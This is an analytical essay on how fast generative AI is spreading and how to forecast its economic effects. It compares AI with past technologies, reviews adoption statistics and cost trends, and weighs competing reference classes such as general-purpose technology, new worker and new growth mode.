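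Antibiotics changed life deeply and still spread fast, because doctors, hospitals and pharmacies already existed, patients needed no training, and a course of treatment took days. Video game consoles, by contrast, took decades to reach half of American homes and changed little outside leisure. Four hand-picked cases can't establish how closely depth and slowness go together in general, but they show that neither requires the other.

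Depth depends much more on widespread adoption when it means a change in the growth rate of the whole economy. That rate can't rise much until new methods account for a large share of all production, which requires rebuilding workplaces, moving workers and training people. Deep effects on health or war can come from a much smaller set of changes. The United States, for example, began its full-scale atomic bomb project in 1942 and used the weapon in 1945.

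A forecaster should ask how much else has to change before a technology has its effect, because the complementary investment it needs predicts the delay better than the size of its eventual benefit does.

### What a technology replaces and what it adds

Farming replaced foraging as the main source of food and took over the land that foragers had used. Video games mostly added a pastime to homes that kept their televisions. Computers replaced typewriters, filing cabinets and rooms full of clerks, and they also added things that had no real predecessor, such as web search.

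Replacement is easier to measure, because the old activity has a known size. A machine that halves the labour needed for a task frees 30% of all working hours if the task took up 60% of them, but only 1% if it took up 2%. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines, fertiliser and better crops released most of the workforce for other jobs, which no improvement in farming could do today.

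Additions have no such limit, but they are harder to predict. Nobody could have estimated the value of web search from what people spent on encyclopedias. Additions can also spread quickly because nobody has to scrap existing equipment. Many factory owners, by contrast, waited for their steam plants to wear out before switching to electricity.

When a technology replaces only one activity, the rest of the economy can still limit growth. Computers made calculation almost free, but people still had to decide what to calculate and act on the results. Hanson suggests that the next growth mode could come from a machine that can do most human work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Replacing labour would affect every industry at once, while farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small share of a rich economy.

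## Measuring how far AI has spread

AI companies can log every request to their models, so generative AI, which produces text, images and code on demand, could be documented better than any earlier technology. But outsiders see only parts of those logs and have to rely on traffic estimates and surveys that measure different things. Recent estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from under a fifth to almost nine in ten.

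### Arrival

ChatGPT's adoption lag was close to zero in most countries. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) estimates visits to its website and app. At its launch on 30 November 2022, more than 70% of visits came from the United States. The American share fell to about 25% within a month, because use grew faster elsewhere, and later settled near 20%. By March 2024 the traffic came from 209 of the world's 218 economies. There was no data for the other nine, which include Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

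The estimates come from Semrush, a company that tracks browsing by large panels of people and uses internet addresses to assign visits to countries. In a 2025 update, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, list several kinds of use that web traffic misses or misplaces:

- visits by people who hide their location with a virtual private network
- much of the use in China, because Semrush sees little of the traffic from the search engine Baidu
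- AI inside other products, such as search engines and phone assistants
- software that sends requests directly to a model, and models that firms run on their own computers

The last two are growing quickly, so web traffic probably understates AI use more each year.

Web traffic can also overstate the number of users. Liu and Wang put ChatGPT's monthly users at about 500 million in mid-2023, but Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* gives only 110 million for January 2024. Part of the gap is probably because the lower figure is for weekly users. Someone who opens ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop may also count as two visitors. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* removes duplicates from its counts of visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to limit this problem.

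### How many people use it

The broadest international estimates come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It uses anonymous data from its own software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The table adds newer figures from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家, and from a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

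| Area | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |

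The worldwide figure of 18.8% is equivalent to about 1 billion people. If it kept rising by one percentage point a quarter, it would pass 50% in 2034, though adoption rarely rises at a constant rate.

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it did, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio barely changed, with the North's rate going from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. About four-fifths of working-age people live in the South, so roughly two-thirds of AI users live there despite its lower rate.

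The gap looks much larger in web traffic. Liu and colleagues estimate that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with about 5% in middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The two estimates differ partly because Microsoft counts other chatbots, including those popular in China, where few people use ChatGPT.

Microsoft's figures also have gaps. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), some countries without enough data receive a regional average, and coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also excludes AI features inside other software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

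Surveys give higher figures. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, almost twice Microsoft's 28.3% for the second half of that year. Respondents can include AI tools that Microsoft doesn't track, but they can also misremember. Because the survey was online, it may also have attracted keener users of technology.

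Estimates also depend on how recently someone must have used AI to count as a user. Epoch AI estimates that about 30% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly by the spring of 2025, but only 7.4% used it daily in March. The weekly figure may be too high. The daily estimate assumes that 15.7% of users are American, and applying the same assumption to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April would put weekly use at 23% of Americans.

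### A comparison with the internet

Bick and colleagues found that 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI about three years after ChatGPT's release, while about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. Both figures come from surveys, so this comparison is fairer than one between survey data on the internet and Microsoft's data on AI, which would make the two technologies appear to have spread about equally fast.

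The comparison is good evidence that more Americans started using generative AI within three years than had started using the internet, but much weaker evidence that they found AI more useful. In 1995 many families had to buy a computer for more than $1,000 and pay for a connection before they could go online, whereas ChatGPT was free and worked on devices people already owned.

The start dates also favour AI. The internet took 29 years to reach 30%, counted from ARPANET's first connections in 1969. Generative AI has a much shorter prehistory, and Epoch AI notes that counting from GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT, would add only about two years. The comparison also doesn't show how much people used either technology, or how many will eventually use AI.

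Epoch AI reached a similar result with a larger set of household technologies, from electricity to the microwave oven. Its trend predicts that a product launched in 2022 would take about 8 years to reach 10% of American homes and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT reached those shares of the population in just under 2 years and about 2.5 years. Comparing homes with people probably understates ChatGPT's lead, since a whole household counts as soon as one member uses a technology. Even if the true share of weekly users in spring 2025 was 23%, ChatGPT was far ahead of the trend.

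### Why business surveys disagree

Estimates for businesses vary even more. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey with payment records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards. The US Census Bureau runs the main official survey.

| Source | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
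| Ramp, September 2026 | American businesses in Ramp's payment data | Business paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Census Bureau, late 2025, broader question | American businesses of all sizes | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | About 17–18% |
| Census Bureau, mid-2025, original question | American businesses of all sizes | Used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10% |

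The Census Bureau's figure rose sharply when the bureau changed its question, because many firms use AI for marketing or paperwork and don't regard that as producing goods or services. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a surge in adoption that mostly didn't happen. The original question is more useful for measuring growth. By that measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, and had nearly tripled by mid-2025.

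Ramp's figure misses firms whose employees use free tools or their own accounts. Such use could be common. In a 2024 survey cited by Liu and Wang, four out of five knowledge workers who used AI brought their own tools to work. On the other hand, Epoch AI cautions that Ramp's customers may adopt technology earlier than other firms.

Firm size explains much of the remaining difference. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most American businesses have only a few employees. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500. If 10% of the small firms and 80% of the large ones use AI, only 17% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of all workers. The 17% figure is a better guide to how many owners have adopted AI, and the 74% figure to how many workers might come across it.

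### How much people use it

People who use AI are using it more. Liu and colleagues estimate that between April 2024 and April 2025, the number of ChatGPT users rose by 42%, visits per user rose by 50%, and the average visit lengthened from 7 to 15 minutes. Together, these increases imply that total time on ChatGPT grew about 4.6-fold. Users may have spent some of the extra time waiting for newer models that take longer to answer. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also finds that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, over time.

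*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues based on OpenAI's data, counted about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year.

The share of working hours in which people use AI is a better guide to its economic effects than the share of people who use it. More than half of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025, but Bick and colleagues estimate that workers used it during only 5.7% of their working hours, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

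The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Anthropic's model Claude by the work tasks they resemble. By the January 2026 edition, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% a year earlier. A task counts even if few people use Claude for it, so the share doesn't show how many workers use AI or how much of their work it does. Some of the use may also come from people outside the occupation, since a student's legal question can be counted as a lawyer's task. The share is cumulative across editions, so it cannot fall.

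Programmers probably use AI more intensively than any other large group of workers. According to Microsoft, developers uploaded code to the website GitHub 78% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Proposed code changes linked to AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. This increase shows that agents had become part of ordinary development work, though more code does not necessarily mean more useful software.

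There is less evidence on spending. About 4% of ChatGPT's users paid for it in April 2025, down from 5.5% in January 2024, because the number of free users grew faster. Businesses pay much more. Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025* used Ramp's data to put the average AI contract at about $530,000, although a few very large contracts could raise that average well above what a typical firm spends. Microsoft reported that the number of customers who pay for its Copilot assistant based on usage grew by more than 75% between July and September 2026 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). It did not say how many there were, so the increase may be small in absolute terms.

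### Effects on productivity

AI has had no obvious effect on American productivity figures so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth was faster than in the two decades before 1995 but slower than in the computer boom that followed. It was also at the low end of its range over the previous two years, even though AI use had grown throughout.

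People spent little of their working time using AI, so a large effect on productivity would have been surprising. Bick and colleagues estimate from workers' own reports that generative AI saved time equal to 1.6% of all working hours by August 2025. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, productivity growth since ChatGPT's release would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year higher. Productivity growth often varies by more than that for other reasons. Workers may also overestimate the time they save, or not spend it working. The national figures therefore don't show whether AI had a modest benefit or none, though they are evidence against a very large one.

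In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman similarly called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. The effect was so small because most of the money went on imports. Construction and rising share prices can raise GDP even if nobody works more productively with AI, so a strong economy is poor evidence that AI has spread deeply.

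Optimists reply that the electric motor and the computer also took decades to raise productivity growth. That is a reasonable argument for expecting larger gains later, but without further evidence, people could use it to explain away any disappointing result. The best evidence would be firms reorganising their work around AI, which surveys of whether firms use AI can't detect.

### What speeds and slows the spread

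**Price.** Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two. The rate varies widely from case to case. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, or more than 80-fold a year.

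Customers' bills may not fall nearly as fast, because many customers move to better models. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through one service, OpenRouter, switched to the newest model within two months. For people who already use free chatbots, cheaper computing mostly means companies can afford to give them better models.

**Devices and internet access.** AI is harder to use without a device or an internet connection. In Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, 90.1% of people in the Global North were online, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access shows that about 31% of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. The North's rate is 1.3 times the South's among people online and 1.8 times among the whole population, so lack of internet access accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

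**Income and type of work.** In March 2024, the median high-income country had 5.3 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user as the median lower-middle-income country. Income is not the only factor. The Philippines has 1.4% of the US's GDP but generated almost 20% as much AI traffic as the US did. Liu and Wang attribute this to its large outsourcing industry, whose workers do the kind of office tasks that chatbots are good at.

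**Language.** Liu and Wang also found more ChatGPT use in English-speaking countries, after allowing for income and several other differences. Models have since improved in other languages. On a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. Microsoft links the rapid growth of AI use in South Korea and Japan partly to such improvements. The timing is consistent with this, particularly in South Korea, where ChatGPT use surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. But Japan's government also introduced policies to promote AI during this period, so it is hard to tell how much language mattered.

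Some people and institutions could use AI but choose not to. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Such decisions can be temporary. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the block that May.

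Even a lasting ban might barely change the adoption figures. Microsoft counts only people aged 15 and over, which excludes almost everyone covered by New York's ban. A Los Angeles teenager who stopped using a chatbot in class but kept using it at home would still count as a user.

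## Choosing which past cases to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster bases a forecast on. For AI, the choice of reference class can matter more than anything in the data. American factories took 40 years or more to reorganise around electric motors, while a capable new employee is often useful within six months. A forecaster who compares AI to electric motors will therefore expect its effects to take about 80 times as long as one who compares it to a new employee.

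Psychologists call forecasting from a reference class the outside view. Forecasters who take the inside view work through the details of the present case and imagine how it will unfold. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* argues that people trust inside views too much, because errors build up quickly when they reason about details. They usually defend the habit by claiming that the present case is an exception. The warning is fair, but past cases can't show which class AI belongs to, so a forecaster has to decide that by looking at what AI can do.

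| Reference class | Past cases | Time to large effects | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | Steam, electricity, computers | Decades | People have to redesign their work around it |
| New worker | Immigrants, new employees | Months to a few years | It can do whole jobs and learn the rest by itself |
| Growth mode | Farming, industry | A few years | It can replace most human labour |

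### AI as another general-purpose technology

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argued in 2024 that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so AI will probably take decades. He expects the result to be enormous, and considers sustained growth of more than 10% a year plausible. But he thinks the same things that slowed steam will slow AI. Early versions suit only a few jobs, engineers need time to improve them, and users then have to redesign whole systems.

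The argument relies on a trend with only two points. If farming took 3,000 years and industry 200 to 300, the second transition was 10 to 15 times as fast as the first, and another speed-up of that size would mean the AI transition takes 13 to 30 years. Even if that estimate is right, the start date is unclear. A 20-year transition would end in 2037 if it began with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, and in 2042 if it began with ChatGPT. So "decades" could mean that most of the change is only ten years away.

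Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate four stages:

- invention of new methods, such as large language models
- innovation, which turns methods into products
- adoption, when a person or firm decides to use a product
- diffusion, the wider process that can require new laws, habits and ways of organising firms

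In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. People who build simple apps with it are early adopters.

Rapid progress in the first stage doesn't guarantee rapid progress in the others, because developers need feedback from real use to improve their products. The game-playing program AlphaZero could get this feedback by playing against itself. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training, while the work behind Waymo's self-driving cars goes back 20 years. Waymo had to test each version on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

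A lot of useful knowledge also exists only in the heads of an organisation's staff. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers may have to repeat the cycle of testing and improvement in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

The software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on the doctor having spotted the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

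They also doubt that AI will ever automate most of the economy at a single moment. When machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. On this view, the list of valuable human tasks changes as fast as AI improves.

The position has since become less dismissive of rapid progress in AI itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. If discovery takes 4 years and trials and approval take 8, instant discovery would cut the total only from 12 years to 8.

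Kapoor and colleagues think the 8 years could be shortened, and ask how regulators could make testing faster. The historical delays came partly from institutions that people could have changed, so forecasters can reasonably treat decades as the default for AI, but not as a minimum.

General-purpose technologies are also a mixed group. *The Boring Truth About AI* (Bhide, 2024) compares AI to technologies that developed gradually, from steam engines to antibiotics. But antibiotics spread far faster than steam engines. Even if AI is a general-purpose technology, we still have to decide which others it resembles.

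*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes a different objection, that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. The paper accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and even that Narayanan and Kapoor may turn out to be closer to the truth about jobs by 2035. Its objection is correct, since industrial growth was also slow for its first few decades.

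### AI as a new worker

A common reply to Crawford is that economies absorb people much faster than they absorb machines. An educated and enterprising immigrant looks for useful work, learns the local habits and may be earning a living within months, without anyone having to redesign a factory first. If AI could do the same, the history of electricity would be the wrong comparison.

The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this point by distinguishing complements, which make a worker more productive, from substitutes, which do the work instead. Artists may spend decades learning to get the most out of digital drawing tools, but a client can replace an artist with an image generator as soon as the generator is good enough.

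Gwern wanted decorative capital letters for a website and expected to pay artists thousands of dollars and wait months. The night image generators became good enough, he stopped looking for artists. He later made ten letters he would never have paid an artist for, for a Halloween design that visitors would see for a few hours a year.

This is good evidence that one buyer can quickly switch to a self-contained product, but much weaker evidence about how fast a whole economy can switch. Farming replaced foraging, but it took more than 3,000 years to spread across Europe because farming families had to grow and resettle. A substitute can spread only as fast as its supply grows. Companies can copy AI software in seconds, but each running copy needs computer chips and electricity.

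Mass immigration is a better test than a single immigrant. Immigration from the former Soviet Union raised Israel's population by 12% between 1990 and 1994, according to *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (Friedberg, 2001). Many of the immigrants were engineers or doctors, and many at first took jobs well below their qualifications. So workers can enter an economy quickly but still take years to get the work they do best. Unlike AI software, immigrants can also do manual work, sign contracts and take legal responsibility for mistakes.

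Another reason to expect AI to spread faster than other technologies is that it could install itself. Engineers had to design each electric factory, and managers had to learn how to run it. A sufficiently capable AI agent could study a firm's records, write the software the firm needs and train the staff. If most of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled labour, AI would remove that shortage as it spread.

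The AI Futures Project combines several of these arguments in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its reply argues that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that it fits easily into existing work. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal. The sepsis tool needed meetings, contracts and training sessions, while doctors simply began asking ChatGPT about their patients, often without telling their employers.

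The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure probably overstates use, because the survey seems to have covered only doctors who already used language models. In another survey the group cites, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Even if both figures are too high, they show that people in cautious professions can start using AI before their institutions have decided anything.

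But consulting AI is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it. Some offices still ask for ink signatures and faxes four decades after their staff began using email. The immigrant comparison fits doctors' first use of AI well, but we can learn little from their experience about how long deeper change will take.

### AI as a new growth mode

Hanson's reference class is smaller, containing only changes that started a new growth mode, such as farming and industry. *Outside View of Singularity* also includes the first animal brains, about 600 million years ago, and the first humans, about 2 million years ago. Because earlier transitions were short compared with the doubling times of the growth modes before them, Hanson expects the next one to take a few years at most.

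Unlike the other two, this approach doesn't require a forecaster to know which bottlenecks will matter, because the time the farming and industrial transitions took already includes the delays from their own bottlenecks. If AI replaces labour across the economy, it is also more like farming or industry than like the electric motor, which left people to do most of the work.

But the class can't show whether AI will start a new growth mode. Computers also looked important, yet world growth stayed roughly steady. Two to four transitions, separated by anything from 10,000 years to hundreds of millions, are far too few to establish a schedule, although Hanson argued that another was perhaps overdue. The comparison is useful only for a conditional forecast: if AI can do most human work, the change could be much faster than electrification was.

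It also measures something different from the other classes. Growth can speed up while many people still live as they did before, as happened during early industrialisation. The growth rate could therefore shift within a few years even if AI took much longer to reach every village.

### Does AI replace people or assist them?

The choice between these classes depends most on how much AI can do without people. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of the AI Futures Project agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became fully general, and that fully general AI would not if it arrived soon. They disagreed about when, or whether, AI would become fully general.

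In one of the most direct tests, *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Reviewers judged whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the share of the next-best models in Anthropic's comparison.

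An increase like that can make AI worth using long before it is reliable. Suppose a company would pay a freelancer $500 for a project. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it costs $50, and if the attempt fails, the company hires the freelancer anyway. With a success rate of 2.5%, trying AI first costs an average of $558 per project, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the average falls to $364. The break-even point is a success rate of 14%, which AI passed during those 13 months.

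The company in this example still hires a freelancer for 59% of its projects, and somebody has to check all of them. The index also uses projects with a complete brief and leaves out work that depends on meetings or teamwork, so it probably overstates how much of an ordinary office job AI could do alone. The index is strong evidence that AI was moving rapidly towards substitution, but it also clearly shows that AI had not reached that point by November 2026.

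Software companies are further ahead, but people are still heavily involved. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the share was up from 50% the previous autumn and that engineers had to approve the code. In a wider survey, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42% of their code in 2025. Hale (2026) points out in *AI agents are great at writing new code* that reviewing the code then becomes the bottleneck.

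Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Agents made the rest without that help. The laboratory had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. The 88% doesn't measure how much work was left for people, because a change counts the same whether an engineer typed one sentence of guidance or spent two days on it.

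A standard formula from computing shows why the remaining human work matters so much. If AI takes over a share p of a project and does that part s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as a person:

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
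| 100% | 100 times |

If 60% of the work is automated, even an infinitely fast AI could not raise the speed-up above 2.5 times. Going from 99% to 100% doubles the speed. AI can therefore look like a normal productivity tool when most of the work is automated, even though automating the last part can have a far larger effect than automating the first. This is why people can agree about what AI does today and still choose different past cases to compare it with.

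There is some disagreement about whether the larger effects have begun at AI laboratories. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. By this he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His claim can be true even if AI progress hasn't sped up, since the research may have become harder at the same time. The October measurements are better evidence about speed than a general remark in an interview, but they are slightly older and come from only one company.

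Open-ended research seems harder for AI than writing code. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI has improved much faster at tasks whose results are easy to check. If so, a forecaster who relies on tests with clear right answers will put AI in the "new worker" class too early.

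### How much of the delay is labour?

An AI that could install itself would remove delays caused by a shortage of engineers, but it would do less to shorten delays from law, trust or physical construction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that many limits on AI are external, so a system couldn't remove them by improving itself.

Electrification was slow because engineers and managers took years to learn to use individual motors, and because factories already had working steam plants that had yet to wear out. Capable AI might have shortened the learning, but it would not have made the steam plants wear out any sooner. Work done on computers requires much less rebuilding. To start using an AI agent, a firm may only need to sign a new contract and give the agent access to its files.

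Self-driving cars are a harder case, and the two camps interpret them differently. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It infers that self-driving cars have taken 20 years because today's AI learns inefficiently from data, and that future AI might learn more efficiently. This is a good reply to the claim that learning must be slow.

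But proving that self-driving cars are safe is a separate task from teaching them to drive safely. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far the cars would need to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate for self-driving cars were that high, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be about exp(−1.09n/100,000,000). For 95% confidence, this chance must fall to 5%, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

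Smarter software wouldn't shorten the test, but a fleet of 10,000 cars would cut it to about six and a half weeks. Building trust takes time, but how much time is partly a political choice. It depends on how many cars regulators allow on the road before the proof is complete, and on whether they accept simulations or counts of minor crashes as evidence.

The AI Futures Project expects very capable AI to help remove such limits too, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. This is possible, but it partly assumes the conclusion, since officials would first have to trust the AI or the people using it. The group accepts that factories and robots will present more obstacles than office work. This is sensible, because chemical reactions and building work take time no matter who plans them.

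### Does competition force people to adopt AI?

Institutions that resist AI might lose to others that don't. The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, even though the boldest users determine the pace. It expects AI laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most. Laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. In a survey the project cites, 51% of government employees already used AI daily or several times a week. In 2025 the American defence department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies.

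Taking more risks hasn't always helped companies compete. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving car companies. Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its California licence after an accident and later closed, while Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. They acknowledge that the opposite happened in social media, where competition pushed companies towards ever stronger recommendation algorithms, partly because nobody could easily trace a particular harm to a particular product. Competition probably speeds up adoption most where mistakes do little harm, or where the harm falls on someone other than the company.

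The long survival of steam plants also suggests that competition forces a change only when the total cost of the new technology falls below the running cost of the old one.

AI could meet this condition sooner than electricity did. Factory owners had already paid for their steam plants, but employers have to pay wages every month. Suppose a translation agency spends 90% of its budget on staff. A rival that used AI for most of the work could undercut it at once, without waiting for any equipment to wear out. The agency would be safe only if it had other advantages, such as a licence or customers who wanted a person to be responsible for the result.

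Military competition could be stronger still, because a government that believes its rival has a decisive weapon can't wait for the outcome of market competition. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their forecast of decades doesn't cover it. The American atomic bomb project, which took about three years, is a more relevant precedent.

### Using different classes for different work

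A forecaster can use different reference classes for different parts of the economy. Computer work whose results are easy to check is moving towards the "new worker" class. Programming is the clearest case, and many freelance projects are close behind. Construction, medicine and public administration still look more like users of a general-purpose technology, because rules, equipment and the need for proof cause much of their delay in adopting AI.

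The split can also occur within a single job. A law firm might use AI for most of its document searches within a year, while courts continue to require a human lawyer for decades. An average of the two forecasts would be inaccurate for both parts of the job.

Success at computer work alone would not justify comparing AI with the growth-mode class, because the slower parts of the economy would still limit overall growth. The class would become a better choice if AI began to run whole projects with little help and robots or new institutions removed the slowest steps elsewhere. A fall in the share of code changes that need a person, from 88% to perhaps 20%, would be early evidence that AI was starting to run whole projects. Faster AI progress at the same laboratory would be stronger evidence, since it would show that people were not just slowing the work at another stage.

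## Estimating how long the first holder of a technology stays ahead

The use of a technology can spread much faster than the ability to make it. Romans paid high prices for Chinese silk but never learned to produce it. History in the Margins' *Industrial Espionage* (2025) describes how China sold the cloth abroad but made it a capital crime to export silkworms, their eggs or mulberry seeds.

AI has spread in a similar way. People in almost every country have used ChatGPT, but their requests all went to computers that OpenAI controlled. A company or country that makes a technology can raise its price, cut off customers or keep the best version for itself. If AI becomes a major source of military or economic power, users who can't make it will depend on those who can. A forecaster therefore needs a separate estimate of how long the first maker will stay ahead.

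The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on use, arguing in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. Germany was strong in advanced chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy by using interchangeable parts in products from sewing machines to bicycles. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but failed to computerise its economy at scale. Ding's cases took several decades, and they are good reasons to care about use over that timescale. They are less relevant if a lead in AI could produce a decisive weapon within a few years.

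### Past technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used past races to estimate how far ahead the first project to build a superintelligence might be. The table shows the book's six races between superpowers.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
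| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Some of these gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The dates for the fusion bomb don't match the 36-month gap. In 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion. It didn't test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955, which fits the 36 months. The dates for missiles match when they entered service, but the Soviet Union was the first to test a long-range missile successfully, in 1957.

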